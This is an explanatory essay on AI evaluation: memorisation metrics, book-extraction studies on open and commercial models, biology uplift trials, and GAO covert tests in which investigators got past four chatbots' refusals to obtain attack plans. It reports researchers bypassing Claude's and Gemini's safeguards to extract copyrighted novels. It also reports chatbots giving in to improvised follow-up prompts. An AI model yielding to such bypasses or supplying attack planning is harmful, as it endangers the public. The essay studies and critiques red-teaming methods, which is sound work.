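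Outsiders have filed briefs on both sides. Stein accepted 56 of them on November 6, 2026, and had not yet ruled on fair use when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) described them the following week. One came from Matthew Sag, a law professor who considers the training highly transformative. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) argues that courts should look at a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". The English judges in Looseley's case asked a similar question, whether the police had offered an unexceptional opportunity. Sag's approach makes sense for testing what ChatGPT does for its users, but it wouldn't reveal text that a model has memorised and usually refuses to give.

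### Dividing the passage by the prompt

Researchers who want to know what a model has memorised need a rule for prompts that contain some of the text. Counting a passage as memorised whenever some prompt produces it won't work, because a prompt can include the whole passage and ask the model to repeat it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose comparing lengths instead. They measure length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes:

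**adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the passage ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that yields exactly that passage**

A passage from the training data counts as memorised if its ratio is above one. The reasoning is that a short prompt doesn't have room for a long passage, so the rest must be stored in the model.

Suppose the passage is 100 tokens long and the shortest prompt that produces it has 8 tokens. The ratio is 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5, so the model has memorised the passage. If the shortest prompt has 120 tokens, the ratio is 100 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.83, and the passage doesn't count as memorised. A request to repeat the passage word for word would have to contain all 100 tokens plus the instruction, so it could never raise the ratio above one.

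The ratio partly answers OpenAI's complaint about feeding in portions of articles. If the model's continuation of an article is longer than the prompt, the ratio for that continuation is above one, no matter how the tester chose the opening. The tester doesn't need to find the shortest prompt, since a shorter one would only raise the ratio.

Schwarzschild and colleagues find short prompts with a search program that keeps adjusting a string of tokens until the model produces the target. These prompts are often gibberish that no user would type, so the ratio doesn't measure propensity. To check whether the program could make a model produce arbitrary text from a short prompt, they ran it on 100 strings of random tokens and on sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training. It never found a prompt shorter than the target. By this measure, Pythia-1.4B, a small open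 model, had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations.

The search also found text that a model appeared to have lost. Schwarzschild and colleagues told a Llama 2 chatbot not to give famous quotations. It refused an ordinary request for one, but a prompt with a few extra tokens still produced the quotation exactly. They also tested a version of the chatbot that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Nearly as much of the Harry Potter text was compressible after that training as before, and the chatbot could still answer questions about the books in Russian. Like the password-locked models, these chatbots had an ability that an ordinary prompt didn't reveal.

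### What the ratio gets wrong

Predictable text can get a high ratio even if the model never memorised it. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of asking a chatbot to count from 1 to 1,000. The request is short and the output is very long, but the chatbot only needs to be able to count. They put such cases in a grey area outside their main concern, creative work. They also suggest raising the threshold to the ratio an ordinary file-compression program achieves on the same text. This would help with repetitive phrases, but probably not with counting, since such programs can't count.

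Near copies cause the opposite error because the ratio requires an exact match. A model that reproduces an article with only one comma missing fails the test for the full article. The tester could measure the text on either side of the comma separately, but that wouldn't help with a close paraphrase or a translation.

The shortest prompt is also extremely hard to find, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. If the search finds an 8-token prompt, the ratio is at least 12.5. If the shortest prompt it finds has 120 tokens, an 8-token prompt may still exist. A measured ratio above one is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but one below one is inconclusive. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried another search method, which did slightly worse but showed the same pattern.

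A ratio only slightly above one is less convincing than it looks, because tokens don't all carry the same amount of information. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. Each freely chosen token can then carry up to 15 bits, so an 8-token prompt can carry at most 120 bits and a 90-token prompt up to 1,350. If the model could already predict a 100-token passage well enough to need only 3 bits per token, the whole passage would take 300 bits. The 8-token prompt couldn't contain that much information, but the 90-token prompt could, even though its ratio is 1.11. The Associated Press test suggests that this rarely happens in practice. Still, it would be better to measure in bits, as excess description length does, than in tokens.

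### Two hundred books

A different approach is to give a model part of a book and calculate how likely it is to continue correctly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They chose half of the books at random and the other half by hand, including popular novels and books by authors who had sued Meta.

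They divided each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and computed the probability that the model would write exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of each token's probability. Even a model that gives every correct token a 90 percent probability has only a 0.9⁵⁰, or roughly 0.5 percent, chance of getting all 50 right. They counted a stretch as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 percent.

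Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, with some exceptions. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, extractable stretches covered about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta, the figure was below 0.4 percent in every model.

These differences disappear in an average. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of random passages from the collection that the books came from, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. OpenAI's test of 710 random works could likewise easily miss a few heavily memorised articles. The newspaper presumably chose its hundred examples because they worked, so they don't show how common memorisation is.

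Cooper and colleagues also varied how much of a book they supplied. They could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. To check whether the longer prompts were giving the text away, they repeated the test on books published after the model's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, even 800 tokens of a new book never made its next 50 tokens likely enough to count as extracted. The longer prompts were evidently bringing out text that the model had stored.

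The comparison with new books gives a sign that the model had memorised the passage. The compression ratio would be of little help here, because a prompt of 800 tokens that yields 50 has a ratio of about 0.06, which gives no sign of memorisation.

Llama 3.1 70B needed almost no prompting to reproduce *Harry Potter*. Given the first six tokens of the novel, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book by continuing from its own output. After those six tokens, the researchers supplied only chapter headings. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

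### Four commercial models

Cooper and colleagues worked with open-weight models that continue a text. But commercial chatbots have refusals and filters meant to stop them from reciting books. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried in August and September 2025 to extract books from four of the models that then powered such chatbots: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

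They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked for an exact continuation. If that worked, they kept asking the model to continue without giving it any more of the book. They scored each model by the share of the book it returned in nearly verbatim stretches of at least 100 words.

Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request. Claude and GPT-4.1 didn't, so the researchers made repeated attempts to bypass their safeguards. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

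| Model | Bypassed safeguards to start? | Attempts at bypassing | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 0 | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 0 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these numbers, because they used different settings for each model and looked for those that recovered the most text. Despite the "No" in the table, Gemini did have a filter against reciting copyrighted material. It stopped some early runs, and the researchers adjusted their requests and settings to avoid it.

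A refusal can hide how much of a text a model is able to reproduce. Claude wouldn't continue the book when asked directly, but it returned almost the entire novel after its safeguards were bypassed. The bypass attempts contained no more of the book than the opening request did, so they can't have supplied the other chapters.

The 4 percent recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. The refusal doesn't show that the model hadn't memorized the rest, because the researchers recovered more text when they supplied the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals.

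*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. The researchers tried 13 books, and most of their experiments recovered 10 percent or less of the book. Claude returned nearly the full text of four books, two of which, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, were under copyright in the United States. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none could continue it.

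The finding that the text was in the model holds even though few people would pay $120 to get a novel this way. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a book. The cost and effort affect how much the memorisation harms publishers, and Cooper and colleagues think the effort may also affect whom a court holds responsible.

### Know-how has no original text

Evaluators who worry about weapons or cyberattacks usually can't run such a clear test, because they have no original to compare the output with. Two chemists can also describe the same procedure in different words. Scoring by matching text would give a usable paraphrase zero, and would give a high mark to a word-for-word copy with an error in one quantity that ruins the procedure.

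Ahmed and colleagues ran into the first of these problems when they tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1. The model scored exactly 0 percent, but its output had the right characters in much the same scene, with a pale figure coming out of the trees. They saw similar echoes of plot and theme from all four models, though they didn't measure how common these were. A loose retelling of a novel may or may not infringe copyright, but a retelling of a dangerous procedure is as bad as a copy if it keeps the right steps.

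The compression ratio doesn't work either, because it depends on fixing the exact output in advance. Any chatbot can write a thousand words in reply to an eight-word question, and the ratio of 125 to 1 doesn't show whether those words are true. A model also doesn't need to have memorised a procedure to produce it. It might work out the missing steps from general chemistry, just as it can count to 1,000 without having memorised the numbers. Showing that a procedure never appeared in the training data would therefore rule out memorisation but not capability.

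An evaluator can still exclude what she supplied by asking an expert to list the facts a correct answer needs, crossing out the ones in her prompt, and grading the model only on the rest. If the lemonade recipe has eight steps and her prompt contains two, a chatbot that returns all eight gets credit for six. The grader has to accept any wording or alternative method that would work.

She would also need to weight each fact by how hard it is to find. The words "the stuff bees make" take up little of a prompt, but they may reveal the only step a thief couldn't have guessed. Counting tokens would give this hint almost no weight, and counting steps would give it the same weight as "add water".

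Of these methods, the controls carry over best to red-teaming. Cooper and colleagues used new books to check that long prompts weren't supplying the text. An evaluator could similarly give the same prompt to a model that she has good reason to think lacks the relevant knowledge. If that model also produces the procedure, the prompt probably contained most of it. This control is harder to arrange than it was for the novels, because a book's publication date can show that it wasn't in a model's training data, but there is no comparable way to prove that a model can't work out some chemistry.

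## Biology uplift trials and what the model adds

An evaluator can identify what the model contributed to an answer by ignoring the facts her prompt supplied, but this doesn't tell her whether the contribution would help anyone. A malicious user might have found the same facts in a library within an hour, or might have no idea what to do with them. Researchers who worry that chatbots could help people make biological weapons therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with other resources alone.

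### Differences and ratios

The plainest way to state uplift is as a difference:

**uplift = success rate with the model and other resources − success rate with those resources alone**

Many researchers report a ratio instead:

**uplift ratio = success rate with the model and other resources ÷ success rate with those resources alone**

Suppose amateurs try to copy the company's lemonade well enough to fool a professional taster. With a search engine, 1 percent succeed. Adding a chatbot raises that to 3 percent. If they only have to fool a child, the chatbot raises the success rate from 30 to 60 percent.

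| | 1% to 3% | 30% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 points | 30 points |
| Ratio | 3 | 2 |
| Extra successes per 10,000 attempts | 200 | 3,000 |
| Odds ratio | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The ratio makes the chatbot look more helpful on the professional's test, while the difference makes it look far more helpful on the child's test. Predicting how many forgeries will reach the shops requires the difference, multiplied by the number of people who try. The ratio is useful when the success rates in a trial are unlikely to match those outside it. Paid volunteers may try less hard than real forgers, so the 1 percent may mean little. The threefold gain might still carry over, but that is an assumption. The ratio also has a ceiling. If 30 percent of people succeed without the chatbot, a chatbot can at most roughly triple that rate.

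The odds ratio compares successes per failure in the two groups. It is larger than the ratio of success rates whenever the model helps, and much larger when success is common. A reader who mistakes the odds ratio of 3.5 in the table for a ratio of success rates will think the chatbot more than tripled the success rate, when it doubled it.

### The expert-prompt problem

Suppose a drinks chemist works with a chatbot for an afternoon and makes a lemonade that fools 60 out of 100 tasters. The transcript looks alarming, even though the chemist noticed when the chatbot got the acidity wrong, knew what to ask next and rejected two bad suggestions. Working alone, she would have fooled 50 tasters, so the chatbot added 10 percentage points, but nobody could work that out from the transcript.

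The expert-prompt problem is that when a specialist steers the model, the result includes what the specialist knew. She may not notice her contribution, just as Clever Hans's owner did not notice that he was cueing the horse.

Anthropic had to separate the model's contribution from the experts' own knowledge when more than a dozen specialists tested Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), most of them developed a plan with the model that they judged to have only narrow gaps, though closing those gaps would still have taken substantial outside expertise. Since experts can come up with credible plans without a chatbot, Anthropic paid more attention to how much they thought the model had helped. The median expert gave it a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology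 experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

These ratings are guesses about what the experts would have done alone. Several experts concluded that the model helps most in areas the user knows least about. One cautioned that this impression may arise partly because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field, which seems quite likely.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that expert red-teaming can prove that a dangerous ability exists, but can't show that having the model makes ordinary people systematically better at causing harm. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

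To measure what a model adds, researchers test it with novices, who know too little about the subject for their own knowledge to explain a good result. The researchers also need a control arm, a group that does the same task without the model, because a novice with a search engine can sometimes get surprisingly far. Without a control arm, a tester can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but not how much the advice helped. If researchers assign people to the two arms at random, the arms should be alike on average in talent and patience. The graders shouldn't know which arm produced which work, since a grader who expects the chatbot to help may mark its users generously.

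Testing novices solves the expert-prompt problem, but we learn little about chemists from a trial on novices. If the chatbot takes novices from 1 percent to 3 percent, their uplift is 2 points, while the chemist's was 10. Each number depends on both the chatbot and the kind of person using it.

### The first trials on paper

The early trials, both published in 2024, found little benefit from access to a language model. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the plans did not differ significantly in viability, and the models dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 among the students,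 and neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 found a much larger effect. According to the model's system card, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

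| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | n/a |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

In such small groups, one or two unusually weak participants can change the ratio a good deal. If the control group's average rose five points to 30 and the Opus group's fell five points to 58, the ratio would be 1.9. If each average moved five points the other way, to 20 and 68, the ratio would be 3.4.

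The scores also aren't success rates. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error. If success means a plan without such an error, the success rate was zero in every group, so the difference between groups is zero and the ratio is undefined. Claude made the plans much better as measured by the rubric, but the scores don't establish that any of the plans would work.

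### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written plan leaves out what many biologists consider the hard part of biology, the hands-on work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested how well novices could do that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who came in for up to 39 four-hour sessions. A computer program assigned 76 of them to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

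Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus, three of which formed its core. The staff gave safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones.

The researchers took steps to blind the grading. Participants submitted samples under code numbers and used pseudonyms such as "Wise Wolf". Two couriers who had no part in the grading collected the samples and mixed the two arms together. Participants knew which arm they were in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot.

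| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The main result, in the first row, is that four people succeeded in the AI arm and five in the other arm. One more success in the AI arm would have made the success rates nearly equal. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

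The cell-growing result gives more reason to think the AI helped. Participants with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. The gap among all participants narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is weaker because dropping the others partly undoes the random assignment.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Under the statistical model, this multiplier has a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. They also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps aren't independent,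 because someone who never starts a task fails all of its steps, but the pattern suggests that AI helped people get started.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend without a statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure. That seems fair, because the results make a very large effect unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one.

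The trial would have been large enough if more people had finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, Hong and colleagues calculate. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents forecast success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Both the researchers and the forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them.

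An earlier, smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared novices who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with novices who had only the internet. It also had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

### Novices at a computer

Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI, and SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that tested gpt-oss, reported a very different result in the same month that Hong and colleagues published theirs. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and about 17 percent when novices could also choose from several AI models.

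They report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The plain ratio of 17 to 5 is about 3.4, which is still a large effect and well above any found in the laboratory.

The result came from only 57 people. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without AI, so each served as their own control. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and each typically did one long coding task, either with or without AI. Some participants had worked in AI testing before and knew how to write prompts, which probably made them better than the average novice at getting help from AI.

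On four of the problem sets, the researchers could compare AI-assisted novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. The novices beat the experts on three. This is impressive, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may not be enough time to do their best work on an unfamiliar problem.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. A novice can lower the score by talking herself out of a correct answer the model gave her. This makes the model look less capable than it is, whereas an expert's prompts can make it look more capable. An evaluator therefore shouldn't infer a model's capability from the score of either a novice or a chemist who uses it.

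Safeguards don't seem to have held the novices back much. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants had little difficulty getting the information they needed.

### Trials later in 2026

For its trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic switched from novices to biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the group with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than the six people in the control group, who had only the internet. None of the protocols was complete.

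Anthropic also ran the model by itself five times, with extra tools, and it averaged 4.0 failures, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used the model. On this task, a doctorate in biology seems to have added almost nothing to what the model wrote, though five runs and twelve people are too few to draw conclusions from a difference of 0.3.

In a separate trial, ten such biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophe. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Some participants proposed unworkable ideas, and the model elaborated on them without objecting. Someone with the relevant expertise would presumably have dropped those ideas, so a test that used only experts would have missed the problem.

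The biggest trial, Amazon's, had 527 participants across four kinds of weapon, with 139 assigned to biology (Gupta et al., July 2026). The biology participants had taken at least one relevant university-level course but hadn't finished a degree in the field. They planned an attack with either a search engine or an unreleased model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had been used. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plan with the model on the second, so the researchers could look separately at the model's help with writing a plan and with improving one.

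They found no material uplift in biology by either route. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas, and only radiological weapons met their standard for material uplift. Amazon then trained the model against the problems and updated its content filters, and the model no longer met the standard when retested.

People who revised a plan with the model also had a second day to think about it, and no group revised without the model, so any improvement could have come from the extra day. Because this could make the model look more helpful than it was, the finding of no material uplift in biology is more convincing, but any improvement in other areas is weaker evidence that the model helped.

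Experts rated 19 percent of the biology plans made with the model as reaching expert-level instruction or better. This result is compatible with no material uplift, because a model can give good instruction to someone who would have found the same information with a search engine or who can't use it. A red team that looked only at transcripts could have reported the result as alarming.

### Why the laboratory and the written tests disagree

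Part of the disagreement is statistical. The laboratory trial's interval for the main result extends to 2.62, which includes the 2.53 from Anthropic's written trial, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. The trials also scored participants differently. The written trial gave credit for each good paragraph, but the laboratory trial counted only participants who finished all three core tasks as successes, so it could easily miss help with the early steps.

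Still, sample size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the written trials also disagree with each other. Amazon's trial had far more participants than Anthropic's and found no material uplift in biology.

Hong and colleagues infer that written tests overestimate how useful a model is to a novice in a laboratory. Experts usually write the test questions in technical language, and a novice may not know enough to ask them or to notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

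Bad prompting is another possible explanation. Forty percent of the AI arm never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment seems like an obvious thing to show a chatbot. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI before the trial. Participants who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use probably wouldn't have helped, though more skillful use might have. In its lessons from the trial, METR (2026) lists teaching novices to get the most from new models as an unsolved problem, along with finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation.

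*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by SecureBio and RAND researchers, re-examined one core task to look for that wrong advice. The task began with a choice of materials that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI arm as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed, which made it look as if the others had failed at the hands-on work.

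But many of the 56 had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones. According to their laboratory notebooks, 27 people in the AI arm used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 percent) did. The practical work may therefore have been a good deal easier than it seemed, and the models' mistakes explain some of the failures.

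The 41 percent is probably somewhat too high as an estimate for everyone. People who spotted the right materials despite bad advice may have been more careful in general, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed in the lab anyway. The researchers also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poor prompts much better. They expect a new trial could show more uplift.

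Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the internet-only arm managed to grow cells, a task that people had expected to require a mentor. But about 94 percent of all participants failed to finish the core tasks with eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and free materials, which gives some support to the opposing view.

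A third arm, in which novices get correct written instructions from an expert, would help settle this. If those novices failed as often as the rest, the obstacle would be a lack of hands-on skill, which a better chatbot wouldn't fix. If they did much better, we should expect uplift to grow as the models' advice improves.

Such a trial takes so long that the models it tests are old by the time it is published. METR reports that the laboratory trial took four people more than a year and that its participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. The trial's $1.9 million cost is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since METR puts one leading set of written biology questions at $2.9 million.

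Laboratory robots may also change what novices need to know. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People still built, stocked and repaired it, and the work doesn't show how much such a laboratory would help a novice. OpenAI has begun testing models on laboratory work directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. Tests like this measure capability but not uplift, because they have no human user and no control arm.

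### How much uplift is too much

AI developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. For biology, that threshold is usually a certain amount of uplift to a certain kind of person, so someone has to choose a number for how much uplift is enough.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less in the planning trial would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The measured ratio was 2.53, which Anthropic considered too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. That was sensible, given how much the ratio could vary in groups of ten. Anthropic released the model under its stricter set of protections,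 called ASL-3.

The upper threshold of 5 was less sensible, at least for this trial, because no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25 percent, so a perfect score with Claude would have given a ratio of 4.

Gupta and colleagues use a stricter test for material uplift. The gain has to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who write a plan with the model and for people who revise one. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, that means ten points. If experts thought the model raised the chance of mass casualties from 1 percent to 3, the tripling wouldn't count, however certain they were of it. This seems like the wrong rule for a harm that could kill thousands of people.

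The two developers also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Anthropic asked whether it could rule out uplift, so a small, noisy trial led to more precautions. Under Amazon's rule, a small, noisy trial would tend to find no material uplift, because noise makes statistical significance harder to reach. Amazon's large trial reduces this problem, but a company that applied the same rule with ten people per group could clear even a model that gives large uplift.

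By 2026, Anthropic's system cards no longer based the decision on one ratio. A model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons, and the CB-2 threshold if it can significantly help expert-backed teams to produce new ones far deadlier than Covid-19. Anthropic counts a median expert rating of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, and Mythos Preview reached that rating. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts would have to give a 4, the rating for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview crossed CB-1 but applied the safeguards anyway.

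Two months later, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged the model to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. The debate is therefore now more about experts than novices, and there is less evidence about experts. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the biology assessment for the next version, Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

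Each of these thresholds also depends on what the control arm is allowed to use. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, argues for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. But the internet now includes AI tools. Active Site had to block chatbots and AI summaries on its participants' devices and network, and Zhang and colleagues had their control group switch to a plain list of search results, restrictions that a real attacker would not adopt.

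In its system cards, Anthropic fixes the baseline at the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A fixed baseline shows how gains accumulate across releases. Suppose that 10 percent of novices succeed with the internet of 2023, and that three successive chatbots raise this to 13, 17 and 22 percent. Each step multiplies the success rate by only about 1.3, so a developer who compared each release with the last could call every step small. But the success rate with the third chatbot is 2.2 times the 2023 rate.

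However, a fixed baseline exaggerates what a single company can prevent. If a rival's chatbot already gets novices to 22 percent, keeping an equally good one off the market protects nobody, just as withholding the chemical from Russell's partners would have done little when they had two more bottles. The 2023 baseline is right for judging how much danger AI has added, and the current baseline is right for judging how much one more release would add. If a system card gave both numbers, readers could see which one the developer's decision depends on.

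## The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The biology trials compared people with and without a chatbot, which takes many volunteers and sometimes months. A covert test is much quicker. An investigator opens an account under a false identity, asks for something dangerous and records the response. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, ran four such tests, one each on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to look into malicious uses of AI.

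The GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is dated October 16 and was published on November 18. At some point, each of the four chatbots' safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got around the safeguards every time, and obtained information from each chatbot that the GAO thought someone could use to carry out an attack.

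### Two scenarios and a time limit

The GAO chose the four chatbots because they were among the most used in April 2026. After talking to experts, it settled on two scenarios: an attack with an explosive device meant to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and published the results under the letters A to D, without revealing which company's chatbot was which.

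Investigators assigned the scenarios at random, so they couldn't pick the one each chatbot would handle worst. But the results can't be used to rank the chatbots, because each faced only one scenario. Even someone who knew which company was A couldn't tell whether its result reflected the chatbot or the scenario's subject.

According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, Brinsa's (2026) commentary on the report, the investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started on free versions and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. They first tried prewritten prompts drawn from academic studies and from material by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the nonprofit MITRE. When these failed on all four chatbots, the investigators improvised, basing each follow-up on the chatbot's last answers.

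The GAO's testers had agreed to end a test once the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours if it had produced none. Every test took less than 12 hours. The GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, among other things.

A red team that ran only the prewritten prompts would have reported that all four chatbots were safe. Developers can read the same studies and may well have trained their models against the prompts in them, so a fixed list of prompts probably becomes less useful as it becomes better known. Improvising avoids this problem, but an investigator who writes each message after reading the last answer can easily let what he knows into it. A prewritten prompt is the same for every chatbot, and anyone can inspect it for hints.

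ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each chatbot. One success in one attempt is a poor guide to how often the same approach would work, because even a chatbot that gives way in only 5 percent of such tests could do so on the first try. It is hard to believe that all four chatbots were that robust, since the chance of four successes would then be 1 in 160,000. But if each gave way half the time, the chance would be 1 in 16, which is low but hardly impossible.

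### What made a plan viable

The GAO considered a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out with the information provided. Whether the attack succeeded could still depend on traffic, weather or the police.

Brinsa reports that investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director of operational continuity at an association of electric companies to judge whether the chatbots' suggestions were viable. They found and photographed suggested materials, checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities, and visited suggested locations. They didn't build a device. The GAO acknowledged that it couldn't verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

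When investigators visited the sites, they found mistakes in the plans. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one chatbot had put roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have blocked the view another plan relied on. These errors are only mildly reassuring, since an attacker who visited would find them too. Mistakes in the steps that nobody checked could matter more, as bad advice about materials did in Active Site's laboratory trial.

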